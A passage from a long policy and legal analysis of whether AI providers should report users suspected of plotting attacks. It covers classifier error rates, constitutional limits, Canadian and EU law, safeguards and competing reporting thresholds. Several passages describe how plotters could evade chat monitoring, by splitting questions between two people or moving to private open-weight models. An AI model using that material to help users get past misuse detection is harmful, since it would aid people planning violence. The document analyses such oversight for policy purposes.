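| GPT-5.6 Sol (SecureBio) | 1% | 66% | 66 |
| The invented classifier | 0.1% | 90% | 900 |

None of the real systems comes near a ratio of 900. If both stages of the invented example had a ratio of 66, only about one report in 2,300 would concern a plotter. The comparison is a little unfair, because test sets contain many difficult cases, and ordinary chats about recipes and homework are much easier to clear. But *GAVEL* (2026), which tested a detector for several kinds of misuse, found false alarms in 0.8% of one set of ordinary conversations and 8.8% of another.

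All these tests also measure whether a system recognises dangerous content, which is easier than identifying people who are planning an attack. A classifier could score perfectly on these tests and still be poor at finding plotters. If a vaccine researcher and a poisoner ask for the same method, a classifier that flags both is correct by the tests' standard, but reporting the researcher would be a false positive.

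### Can anyone predict an attack?

Finding plotters means predicting what people will do, and professionals do this badly even with far more information than a chat log provides. In 2012 Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled studies of risk-assessment tools covering almost 25,000 people. Of those rated as moderate or high risk by tools designed to predict violence, 41% went on to commit violence. Most of the people in these studies were prisoners or psychiatric patients, among whom violence is fairly common. The same tools would do much worse on the general public because violence is rarer there, which is also why the invented classifier does badly.

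Studies of attackers can easily make statements of intent seem better at predicting violence than they are. The FBI studied 63 people who carried out shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013 and reported in 2018 that 56% had revealed their intentions to somebody beforehand. This supports taking statements like User D's seriously. But the FBI studied only attackers, so its figure doesn't show how many people say similar things and never hurt anyone. Shootings are also a poor guide to how someone would behave while spending a year quietly making a toxin.

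Scale makes the task even harder. A therapist sees dozens of patients and can ask them questions, while an AI platform may have hundreds of millions of users (Fortune, 2026).

Diab argues that threat assessment depends on a person's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons, and that AI companies know almost none of this. The police in Tumbler Ridge knew a good deal about the shooter, having answered several mental-health calls at her home and seized firearms there. The lawful owner then petitioned to get the firearms back. The shooter had also been hospitalized involuntarily more than once.

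Diab takes this as a reason not to make companies report. It can also support reporting, because a chat that means little on its own may mean a lot to an officer who knows the family. If someone's chance of being a plotter, based on police records, were one in 10,000, a single flag from the invented classifier would raise it to about 8%. That is slightly higher than the chance for an average user after both a flag and a human review. But the provider doesn't know which of its users the police already worry about, and the police don't know whose chats to ask for.

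### Who the innocent people would be

The mistakes would fall mostly on people with a reason to write about weapons or violence, such as scientists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's earlier system wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general exam but 26% of those from a much harder, graduate-level one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes.

OpenAI now gives vetted biology organisations separate access with looser limits, and calls action against whole accounts "a coarse tool".

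Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, told the *New York Times*, according to The Star, that false positives include people writing fiction or indulging in fantasy, and researchers who invent credible threats to see how a chatbot responds. These researchers are especially hard to recognise because they are trying to look dangerous. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether similar prompts at other AI companies came from malicious users or from people testing the systems. Journalists, lawyers and victims of violence also use alarming words for good reasons.

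Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts of harming others that horrify them and that they don't want to act on. They may repeatedly ask a chatbot whether they could poison their family by accident, or whether having the thought makes them dangerous. A reviewer could mistake this repetition for persistence like User B's. A police visit would seem to confirm their fear that they are dangerous, and hearing that police had visited others might stop them from asking for help.

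### Who would escape

The hypothetical system reports 97 plotters and misses 23. A real provider couldn't count the plotters it missed, because it learns about them only if they attack or somebody else catches them. OpenAI's catch rate of 94.8% was measured on examples that its staff and outside experts had already recognised as risky.

Sampling chats at random works for common problems but not for rare ones. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations from a mental-health chatbot to look for risks its safety system had missed. If reviewers find no cases in a sample of *n* conversations, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 0.5% for 600 conversations. To show that fewer than one conversation in 10 million came from an undetected plotter, reviewers would have to read 30 million and find none.

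Rechecking old cases would be easier. According to Diab, OpenAI assured Canada's AI minister in March 2026 that it would review past cases under its new criteria. If it published the result, outsiders could see how many people the old criteria had missed, though the count would leave out anyone whom no system had flagged.

Some plotters go undetected because each of their messages looks harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that in its tests on self-harm and violence, typically no single message reveals harmful intent, and the intent may become clear only from the wider conversation. OpenAI therefore also combines safety signals from several conversations. This should catch more of the careful plotters, but it could also make a novelist's six months of research look alarming.

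Others will switch to open-weight models that they run privately. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider operation employed hundreds of people and ran AI models on its own equipment. A lone poisoner has far fewer resources, but running a downloaded model takes much less effort than making a toxin.

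If half the plotters in the invented example moved to private models because they feared being reported, the provider would report about 49 plotters instead of 97. It would still report 1,200 innocent people, because they would have no reason to leave, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 4%. The plotters who stayed would probably be the most careless.

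## What limits do privacy and free speech place on reporting?

Constitutional rights mostly restrain governments, so the US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches doesn't normally apply when a private AI company scans its users' chats and reports a user to the police. If a law requires the scanning, the ban may apply to whatever the company finds. A reporting system also raises a free speech concern, because it may discourage harmless people from asking questions they have a right to ask.

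### When a company searches for the state

The Fourth Amendment generally requires the police to get a warrant before searching someone's private papers. *Is Google a State Agent?* (Gray, 2024) explains that it offers no protection against companies that collect the same information for themselves. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called the authorities. The Supreme Court let a federal agent repeat their search without a warrant because he would learn almost nothing they hadn't already told him.

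The Fourth Amendment does apply to a private party acting as the government's agent. Otherwise the police could avoid the warrant rule by asking someone else to search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test some employees for drugs and allowed them to test others. The Supreme Court applied the Amendment to both kinds of test because the government had encouraged even the optional ones.

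Neil Gorsuch, then a federal appeals judge, applied these ideas to online reporting in the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ackerman* (2016). AOL's filter had matched one of four images attached to Walter Ackerman's email to a known image of child abuse. AOL blocked the email, closed his account and sent the email and its attachments to NCMEC, the clearing house for such reports. An analyst there opened the email and looked at all four images. Gorsuch concluded that NCMEC is part of the government, since Congress gives it powers that no private body has and provides most of its funding. Even if it weren't, he wrote, it would be the government's agent. He also concluded that NCMEC had searched the email without a warrant, because it had looked at more than AOL had.

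The Tenth Circuit still upheld Ackerman's conviction in *United States v. Ackerman* (2020) because NCMEC had relied in good faith on the law as it stood.

*Ackerman* did not hold that AOL was a government agent, and the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Rosenschein* (2025) shows how hard it is to prove that a company is one. Chatstep, a chatroom service, had used Microsoft software to find abuse images that Guy Rosenschein uploaded. The court asked whether the government knew of and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help the police or serve its own ends. Chatstep had found the software through a web search, and it feared that such images would hurt its reputation, drive users away and break advertisers' rules. The judges also stressed that Congress requires companies to report abuse images but not to look for them.

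A duty to report what a company finds is therefore legally safer than a duty to search, because it leaves the company to decide for its own reasons whether to scan chats. If Congress ordered the scanning, the company would be in much the same position as a railway that had to test its staff, and the search would cover hundreds of millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything. A court could then exclude the chats from a trial, along with other evidence that the police found because of them, which could let a guilty person go free.

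A badly drafted reporting duty can also force AI companies to monitor their users. If the law could punish them for missing what they had "reason to suspect", as it can punish banks, they would have to scan everything to be safe. Informal pressure is less risky. A defendant could cite *Skinner* to argue that the state had encouraged the search, pointing to the letter in which 21 prosecutors asked companies to review chats about firearms. He would probably lose, because AI companies have many reasons of their own to look for users who might kill, including the lawsuits they already face.

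Court rulings on warrants also give providers a reason to have a person read chats before reporting them. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an appeals court in California ruled that an investigator needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched to known child abuse images but no employee had viewed. Other appeals courts disagree, because matching digital fingerprints make it almost certain that two images are the same. A classifier's score for a chat is much less certain, so an officer who opened a chat that nobody had read would learn far more than the company knew. A provider can avoid most of this problem if a reviewer reads the relevant messages and sends only those. An officer may still need a warrant for the rest of the account.

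### Does typing to a chatbot give up privacy?

The police don't need a warrant if the user has no reasonable expectation of privacy. Since the 1970s the Supreme Court has held that people have no such expectation for information they voluntarily give a business, such as their bank. On a broad reading, this third-party doctrine covers everything anyone types to ChatGPT. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal court decision on chat histories.

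In June the Supreme Court weakened the doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery had obtained from Google about two hours of location data that Okello Chatrie had allowed it to record. The court ruled 6–3 that this was a search. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the decision casts serious doubt on the doctrine for digital information. Gorsuch, by then on the Supreme Court, compared the location record to an "electronic diary", a description that fits many chats better than it fits a list of coordinates.

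*Chatrie* limits the data police can demand, but it doesn't stop a company from volunteering data, which may now be the more common route. TechSpot reports that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government requests in the second half of 2025. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in one quarter of 2026. The two figures cover different periods, but stronger warrant rules would leave many reported users unprotected.

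The police can also start with a question and try to find out who typed it. In 2025 federal investigators got a warrant to identify a ChatGPT user from his prompts, one of which asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Few people are likely to have asked that, but a similar warrant for everyone who asked how ricin works would identify many students like User A.

### The right to ask

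The First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as the right to speak. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to return a card to the post office before they could receive communist literature from abroad. The justices thought that many readers would be afraid to send the card. A law that required companies to report everyone who asked about nerve agents would have much the same fault, since people would have to reveal their interest to the government to get lawful information.

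In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader, holding that a state may punish advocacy of violence only when the speaker means to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. User B, who keeps asking for production instructions, isn't urging anyone to do anything, so the test hardly applies. Separate rules cover threats like User D's. Courts also treat instructions differently from advocacy. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant to help murderers.

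*Brandenburg* limits punishment, and a referral isn't a punishment, so the decision doesn't require a provider to wait until an attack is imminent before reporting a user. It does, however, affect what legislators can include in a reporting duty. A law could require companies to report signs of a planned poisoning, but a law requiring them to report users who merely praise poisoners would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

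Someone who merely feels watched will struggle to bring a case. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that political activists could not sue over army surveillance just because it deterred them from speaking. Reporting could therefore discourage many lawful questions without any American court ever weighing that harm.

### Do people stop asking?

The best evidence on whether surveillance deters people from seeking information comes from studies of what happened after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was collecting. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, studied 32 months of views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, including chemical weapons, biological weapons and dirty bombs. Views had been rising before the revelations. Afterwards they dropped by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the method,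 and then kept declining. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker asked people which Google searches might get them into trouble with the American government, then tracked how often those searches were made. In the United States, those searches fell by a few per cent compared with others.

These studies show a change in behaviour, which is better evidence than asking people how they feel. But neither had a comparison group that hadn't heard the news, and interest in terrorism also changes for other reasons. Elizabeth Stoycheff's 2016 experiment avoided that problem by randomly choosing which of its 255 participants to remind that the government might be monitoring them. All the participants then saw an invented Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made some of them, mainly those who considered surveillance justified, less willing to give an opinion they thought was unpopular.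 However, the experiment measured what people said they would do, and it concerned politics rather than weapons.

There is less evidence on chatbots. EFF argues that people will avoid using AI to learn and seek help if their chats have no privacy protection, which is plausible but unmeasured. In interviews for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), one person who had an AI partner feared "being reported because I expressed some political dissatisfaction". *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) records fears of surveillance and prosecution among women who had asked chatbots about reproductive health. These fears concern subjects unrelated to mass murder, so a narrow reporting rule may not reassure people who don't know how narrow it is.

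AI companies could measure the effect themselves. Anthropic, for example, could count questions about chemical weapons, crime fiction and unwanted violent thoughts before and after the Florida arrest became news, without identifying anyone. The objection would be much weaker if the number of questions fell by 1% than if it fell by 30%.

### Canada's argument over monitoring

Canadian courts give users more protection against the police than American courts traditionally have. Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms bans unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court of Canada never adopted the third-party doctrine in its American form. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), it ruled that the police needed a warrant to learn which subscriber had an internet address, even if the provider was willing to tell them. In *R. v. Marakah* (2017), it held that the sender of a text message can expect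 privacy even when the message is on someone else's phone.

*R. v. Cole* (2012) is closer to a provider's referral to police. A school technician found nude photographs of a pupil on a teacher's work laptop, and the school board gave the laptop to the police. The board had acted lawfully, but the police needed a warrant to search the laptop because the board couldn't consent on the teacher's behalf. The research group Citizen Lab and the civil liberties association CCLA (2026) make the same point about consent in opposing a separate bill on police powers.

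In *R. v. Orlandis-Habsburgo* (2017), Ontario's Court of Appeal doubted that section 8 applies when someone independent brings information to the police on their own initiative. But it did apply section 8 where an electricity company regularly shared customers' data with the police. A single report about User D looks like independently volunteered information, while a permanent channel between OpenAI and the RCMP, with official guidelines on what to send, looks more like the electricity company's arrangement.

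The government's Charter Statement on Bill C-34, tabled in the House of Commons of Canada on 19 October 2026, accepts that a law permitting a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. The statement is an explanation for Parliament and says that it isn't a legal opinion. *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill* (Geist, 2026) finds that most of the statement repeats the one for an earlier bill, C-63, and that the new analysis concerns the ban on social media accounts for under-16s. C-63 was designed for social media, so the repeated parts offer little guidance on chatbots.

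The earlier bill also had two safeguards that the government used to defend it. It excluded private messages and didn't make companies search for harmful content, according to University of Ottawa law professor Geist in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*. The new bill, Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act*, has clauses on both subjects but also covers chatbots. Geist sees little difference between a prompt and a search query, text or email. He thinks pressing companies to monitor prompts would revive a 2021 plan that critics attacked for turning platforms into agents of the police. He would rather make companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them, which Bill C-34 partly does.

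The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a legal advocacy group, wants Parliament to reject the bill. In its report, Hannaford (2026) argues that a system can't find every dangerous chat without examining all chats, and that Canadians will avoid asking about terrorism, crime and mental health. He adds that the police may receive private messages that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. Luke Neilson, the group's vice-president, predicts in The Epoch Times that fines will push companies to report harmless people.

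That prediction doesn't match the bill's penalties very well, because a company can be fined for failing to interrupt a dangerous chat but not for failing to report one. A model already has to process every message to answer it, so it can interrupt a chat without anybody reading it. The fear of self-censorship is harder to dismiss, because a user whose chat is interrupted can't tell whether a report will follow.

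Taylor Owen, who directs McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, answers that companies' monitoring of chats is "already happening, in the absence of regulation", as quoted in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026). Rejecting the bill wouldn't stop OpenAI from scanning chats or calling the RCMP. But Owen isn't asking for compulsory reporting. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) call reporting a last resort that does nothing about how companies design their products. They want the thresholds set under public oversight rather than "behind closed doors in San Francisco".

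Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner, warns that once governments can demand personal information, they will always find another reason to want it. Her warning is a good argument against a duty to report but a weaker one against rules that limit reporting. Parliament could forbid companies from reporting users when suspicion is below a certain level, or from sending a user's whole account. Bill C-34 sets no such limits, although the guidelines it calls for could recommend them.

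The Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner has proposed that a judge decide when to release personal information. When referring a user, the provider could describe the chat without naming them, and the judge could decide whether the police get the name. This would work well for User C, who is months from having a weapon, but User D's threat might not leave time for a hearing.

### Europe's ban on general monitoring

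Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general obligation on companies to monitor users or look for illegal activity. The EU's Court of Justice had already applied this principle in *Scarlet Extended* (2011), when it refused to let a music-rights society force an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated songs. In 2019 the court did let Austrian judges order Facebook to remove copies of a particular insult, partly because software could find them without an assessment of each post. Finding people who might be planning a poisoning requires that kind of assessment.

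Any limit on a fundamental right in EU law must also be proportionate. The limit must be set out in law, pursue a legitimate aim, help to achieve that aim and go no further than necessary, and its harm must not outweigh its benefit. A duty to scan chats for mass-casualty plots clearly has a legitimate aim. It would help somewhat, though careful plotters could move to private models. It would probably fail on necessity, because legislators could instead require companies to report what they find in the checks they already do. The high number of false alarms would also count against it.

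*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) shows how strict the test can be. France wanted to search everybody's phone and internet records automatically to find terrorists. The Court of Justice allowed this only while the country faced a serious threat to national security that was real and either present or foreseeable, and only with independent review. Those records showed who had contacted whom, so a law that scanned what people wrote would be harder to justify.

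The ban applies to governments, so companies can still choose to scan if data-protection law allows it. European law is therefore close to American law in that a company's duty to report depends on what it happens to know.

### When armed police arrive

A referral can endanger the person referred. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on the risk that automated suicide detection on social media will lead to confrontations with police and needless hospital stays. The *Washington Post*, which counted fatal police shootings in the United States for a decade, found signs of mental illness in about one in five of the people killed.

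In June 2020 a police officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, aged 26, during a wellness check. A former boyfriend in another province had asked for the check because messages from her account worried him. The officer said she had come towards him with a knife. An AI provider would also be far away, with only messages to go on, and a referral that mentions a weapon would make officers even more nervous.

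Some people already make false emergency calls to get armed police sent to a victim's home. They could do the same by typing threats into the victim's AI account, which is another reason for a provider to tell the police that it can't be sure who wrote the messages.

Owen and Hayes accept that OpenAI is reasonable to worry about police turning up unannounced, but don't think a company should settle the matter alone. The provider can reduce the danger by saying whether the user seems suicidal, confused or intent on killing others, and what it doesn't know about any weapon. If the only person at risk is the user, a crisis team is usually a better choice than the police. But a crisis team can't safely enter a flat that may contain a toxin, so User C's case needs specialist officers, preferably with a mental-health worker advising them.

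### Safeguards that both sides could accept

Companies already make referrals, so even people who oppose any duty to report have a reason to want safeguards. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) proposes four for compulsory reporting: sending as little data as possible, limiting its use, requiring legal process and adding independent oversight. Most of these would suit voluntary reports too.

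| Safeguard | What it would involve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A trained person reads the messages in context before any referral | Reviewers read more private chats |
| Minimal data | The provider sends the relevant messages, the model's replies and enough account data to find the user | Leaving out context can mislead the police |
| Notice | The provider tells the user once this can no longer harm an investigation | The police may keep asking for more time |
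| Appeal | The user can challenge the report, and the provider tells the police if it was wrong | The visit has already happened |
| Deletion | The police and the provider delete the chats of people they have cleared | Auditors need some records |
| Audit | An independent body checks a sample of cases, including some that the provider didn't refer | Auditors read private chats too |

The safeguard companies have neglected most is telling users that they have been reported. Cheon and colleagues had three evaluators read 27 public documents from six American AI companies, and none said whether it tells users when it has reported them. American wiretap law offers a model. A judge must normally have the target told within 90 days after the surveillance ends, but can postpone this for good cause. Under a similar rule, someone whom the police quietly looked into and dismissed would at least find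 out, and could ask the company and the police to delete the chat.

Cheon and colleagues also argue that using a chat to punish someone needs its own justification, even if reporting the chat was right. The Florida woman's messages were both the reason for the referral and the alleged crime. A law could let prosecutors use a reported chat to prove what someone meant to do with a toxin, but not to charge them with a threat made only to a chatbot. Prosecutors would lose some cases, mostly against people like User D who turn out to have no weapon, but a company could report User D early with less fear of sending a harmless person to prison for what they typed.

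An audit is the only one of these safeguards that would reveal dangerous users whom a company decided not to report. American legislators would have to draft an audit law carefully, because in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies tell the state how they define and handle hate speech and extremism. The court found that this requirement probably compelled the companies to speak about controversial subjects. A confidential inspection of referral files would be easier to defend, but the public would have to trust the inspector.

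## Which reporting thresholds have been proposed, and whom would each catch?

Someone has to choose a provider's reporting threshold before an audit can show whether the provider followed it. The main proposals differ in what a reviewer must believe about a user and how sure the reviewer must be.

| Threshold | What the reviewer has to believe | How sure the reviewer has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent and credible threat | The user may soon hurt someone | Sure enough to take the danger seriously |
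| Attempt | The user intends a crime and has gone beyond preparing it | Not fixed by the law of attempt, which was written for trials |
| Suspected preparatory offence | The user has committed a crime such as possessing a toxin without a peaceful purpose | Reasonable grounds to suspect |
| Sliding scale | The user may be planning an attack | Less sure as the possible harm grows |
| Two tiers | A serious and imminent threat triggers a duty to report, and the provider may choose to report lesser concerns | Fairly sure for the duty, with the rest left to the provider |

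OpenAI uses a version of the imminent-and-credible test. European shops that sell explosives precursors work under something close to the suspected-offence test.

### Proposals that keep imminence

New York University's Center on Tech Policy has proposed a framework for users whose violent planning falls between the cases meant for 988, the US mental-health crisis line, and 911, the emergency number. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*, a summary of the centre's report, the framework covers private signs of planning that appear before anyone has made a public threat or clearly broken the law.

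Under this framework, providers would refer "credible, specific, and imminent threats of serious violence" after human review. They would use their own judgement about content that is worrying but not clearly illegal, and could direct users in crisis to 988. The law would mainly require each provider to publish a policy for escalating violent cases and follow it in good faith. Providers would have no general duty to monitor users.

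A regulator could enforce this proposal more easily than a duty to identify dangerous people correctly, because it could compare a case file with the published policy. The proposal also goes further than Canada's Bill C-34, which lets a provider say that it has no criteria. But the word "specific" makes the top tier narrower than OpenAI's current test, which no longer requires a user to state the target, means or timing.

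Van Dort, who writes for a University of Minnesota law journal, proposes a rule modeled on the American law on child sexual abuse material. Providers would have to report serious threats to a tip line, but would not have to search for them. Experts would then decide which reports to pass to the police. She argues that this would relieve companies of a stressful decision and some of the liability that comes with it.

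Her proposal describes the trigger both as a credible threat of serious, imminent harm and as content that a provider's algorithms have flagged as a serious threat. These two triggers would have very different results. In the earlier invented example, the classifier flagged 1.2 million people and human reviewers forwarded about 1,300 of them. If a flag alone triggered the duty, the tip line would receive reports on all 1.2 million, and a provider could escape most of the work by making its classifier less sensitive. Lior avoids this problem by starting the duty only after a human has reviewed the flag.

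Neither framework would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter in June 2025, when the company says it found no credible and imminent planning. Van Dort accepts that her law might not resolve such a case. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary predicts that a legal minimum would probably differ little from the policy OpenAI already had. She wants the police to look into serious concerns "even if it's not imminent", but says reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". A law that did not require imminence would therefore need some other condition to limit the number of reports.

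### An exception for preparation

Cheon and colleagues keep imminence as the normal threshold but allow an exception when a user is visibly preparing an attack. They compared three sets of American rules on breaking a confidence to prevent harm: federal medical privacy rules, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. All three require serious harm and an honest or factual basis for the belief, so Cheon and colleagues treat both as essential. Only California requires an identifiable victim, so their proposal lets a provider report without one in narrow circumstances.

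By that method, imminence should be required too, because they find it in some form in all three sets of rules. But they relax it because a strict rule would miss a user who reveals concrete preparations but no date. Relaxing it is easier to defend than they suggest. The Stored Communications Act refers to an emergency but doesn't explicitly require imminent danger, and California's duty to protect a patient's intended victim depends on a serious threat.

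The exception applies when the means and preparations are concrete, and a human reviewer has confirmed that the user intends to attack and could realistically do so. The provider must also have published the exception in advance. It could cover someone who describes buying a rifle and scouting a school but gives no date.

User C is a harder case because they have repeatedly asked for production instructions and claim to have bought materials, but have never said why. If a reviewer can confirm an intention only when the user states it, the exception will miss User C and most other careful people. The exception probably covers User C if a reviewer may infer intention from the lack of any believable innocent purpose, as jurors often do.

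### Reporting the request itself

Most of these proposals cover all kinds of violence, but the commentary by de Mello Barreto focuses on catastrophic misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It suggests that automated systems look only for indicators fixed in advance, such as efforts to get a model's help building a biological weapon. Companies could not hand over unflagged conversations in bulk, and would delete the data after a set period unless a warrant required them to keep it. The police could use the data only to prevent catastrophic harm, even if they found evidence of another crime.

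De Mello Barreto offers these as possible safeguards for a monitoring law, not as a finished reporting rule. If matching an indicator did trigger a report, the results would be almost the reverse of those under an imminence test. User B, who keeps asking for production instructions, would match immediately, while User D, who threatens to kill people at a named place but doesn't ask for help with a weapon, might never match.

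The limits on police use would make a mistaken report less damaging. A student who asked about a pathogen and also mentioned buying cannabis would not face a drugs charge. But the limits wouldn't reduce the number of students reported.

### The case against any duty

Diab, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, opposes any legal duty to report. Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious transactions. Diab thinks AI companies differ because they would have to interpret what people write and predict what they will do, knowing almost nothing about their lives. People often use violent language with chatbots when they are writing crime novels, playing games or venting. Users who feared a police report might stop discussing difficult feelings with a chatbot.

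Diab overstates the contrast with doctors. A doctor who sees a bruise also has to infer what caused it and judge whether the child is in danger. Diab's examples also fit some users better than others. Many novelists write threats like User D's, but very few need working production instructions, and even fewer buy the materials.

Diab wants governments to negotiate voluntary standards with each large provider, drawing on police and mental-health expertise, instead of imposing a duty to report. That could well improve the reviewers' decisions, and governments could revise an agreement faster than a statute. But the parties would still have to agree on when a provider should call the police. Unless they published that threshold, users would know less about it than they would under a law.

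### Should an attempt be the trigger?

A legislature could also have providers report a user only when the user's conduct amounts to a criminal attempt. One advantage is that courts have decided attempt cases for well over a century, so providers could train reviewers on real examples and users could find out roughly what counts. But courts apply conflicting tests. Charity Lehnert's unfinished pipe bombs supported a conviction for attempted murder in Colorado and probably would not have in Germany. A reviewer would have to choose between these tests, possibly without knowing the user's country.

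The law of attempt also leaves people room to change their minds. Lincoln Peaslee, who turned back on his way to burn down his workshop, had a good reason to do so if it would keep him out of prison. An early report leaves that reason in place, because a person whom the police visit can still avoid a conviction for attempt by giving up the plan, and the visit may persuade them to. The case against early reporting is stronger when possessing the materials is already a serious crime, since a report could then send someone to prison who was about to throw them away.

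The best argument for using attempt as the threshold is that it limits the company's discretion. A reviewer couldn't report people just for having disturbing politics or fantasies. Under this rule, a provider that hosted the chats of Gilberto Valle, the police officer who wrote about cannibalism, would probably have had no grounds to report them.

But the law of attempt determines whom the state may punish, while a provider that refers a user is only asking the police to find out more. American courts have long treated punishment and investigation as separate questions. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a Cleveland detective watched two men take turns walking past a shop and looking into its window, about two dozen times in total. He suspected that they were planning a robbery, stopped them and found that both were carrying guns. No robbery had begun, and each walk past the window looked innocent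 by itself, but the US Supreme Court upheld the search because the acts taken together justified further investigation.

The delay matters more for mass-casualty weapons than for a robbery. A person making a toxin may spend months asking questions, buying equipment and practising, and the provider may see only the questions. Once the conduct amounts to an attempt, most of it is probably happening in a garage or a kitchen, where the provider can't see it. The supplier that reported Khalid Aldawsari's order would have had nothing to report if it had waited for evidence of an attempt.

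A supporter of the attempt test could have the law require providers to report only attempts, and leave lesser cases to their judgement. This is coherent, but the legal duty would almost never apply, because a chat is hardly ever an attempt. It would matter mainly for AI agents that place orders, as User E's does.

### Borrowing the factors without the cut-off

The attempt cases may be more useful for showing reviewers what to look for. Judges and the drafters of the Model Penal Code repeatedly considered whether the person's conduct corroborated a criminal purpose, whether the person had acquired materials, and whether there was a target. A provider could refer a user when it had evidence of a harmful purpose and either an acquisition or a target, without deciding how much the user still had to do. Cheon and colleagues similarly ask companies to publish the facts that decide a referral,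 such as the target, means, timing and preparation.

A weakness of this approach is that a user can supply a purpose and a target just by typing them, as Valle did in his chats. Requiring the provider to verify the facts would be too strict, because the provider can seldom confirm anything that happens outside its own system.

A reasonable compromise would be to look for a detail that the police could check without disturbing the user. If User C names the shop that sold the chemicals, an officer can ask the shop. If the shop has no record of the sale, the police may not need to visit User C. A claim without such a detail would count for less, though a reviewer might still refer the user to the police if the weapon were dangerous enough.

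### The six users

The table applies each threshold to what the provider would know, which in User C's case is only what User C has said. It treats an effort to obtain production instructions as matching de Mello Barreto's indicators.

| Threshold | A, curious student | B, persistent requests | C, claims to have materials | D, names a place | E, orders through an agent | F, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
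| Imminent and credible threat | No | No | Probably not | Probably | Probably not | Only if an attack seems close |
| Attempt | No | No | Rarely | No | Possibly | Rarely |
| Suspected preparatory offence | No | Perhaps in Britain | Yes, if the law covers the materials | Only if the law counts threats | Yes, if the law covers the materials | Yes, if either has such materials |
| Sliding scale | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
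| New York University's two tiers | No | Provider decides | Unclear | Refer, if imminent | Unclear | Depends on their plan |
| Cheon and colleagues' exception | No | No | If reviewers may infer intent | No, without means | If reviewers may infer intent | Depends on their preparations |
| Request for help with a weapon | No | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps | Yes, if they ask for it |
| Borrowed factors | No | No | Yes, with a detail the police can check | Yes | Usually | Depends on what they have done |

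User C and User E may fall between New York University's tiers. Possessing the materials may already be a crime, so their cases go beyond content that is "concerning but not clearly illegal", but neither user poses an obviously imminent threat. Lawmakers could close this gap by adding suspected weapons offences to the top tier.

Whether a threshold catches User D depends on how much weight it gives to words. User D has named a place, which makes the threat specific, but has given no date and shown no means. Someone who reads "imminent" strictly could therefore decline to report, while someone who accepts OpenAI's looser approach probably would report. If a reviewer believes the threat, it makes sense to report it despite this doubt, because a person with a car or a kitchen knife has the means to kill and may not mention it.

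The result depends largely on whether a reviewer notices that User F is two people. If each asks half of the questions, neither half may look worrying, and a reviewer who treats them as one confused user may dismiss the case.

The proposed thresholds differ most over User B. The argument for reporting User B is that a biological weapons project may look like a long series of questions, competent people say little about their purpose, and the possible harm is enormous. The US Supreme Court left some room for this reasoning in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). It ruled that an anonymous tip about a boy carrying a gun did not justify searching him, but it declined to say that a tip about a bomb would have to be as reliable. The comparison is limited because such a tip alleges that someone has a bomb, while User B has only asked for instructions.

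On the earlier invented figures, reporting User B would be worthwhile only if persistence were about 1,000 times as common among plotters as among other users. That seems unlikely, since testers, teenagers and teachers all reword requests. Providers also cause some of the persistence themselves, because a vaccine researcher who is wrongly blocked by a classifier will try again in different words.

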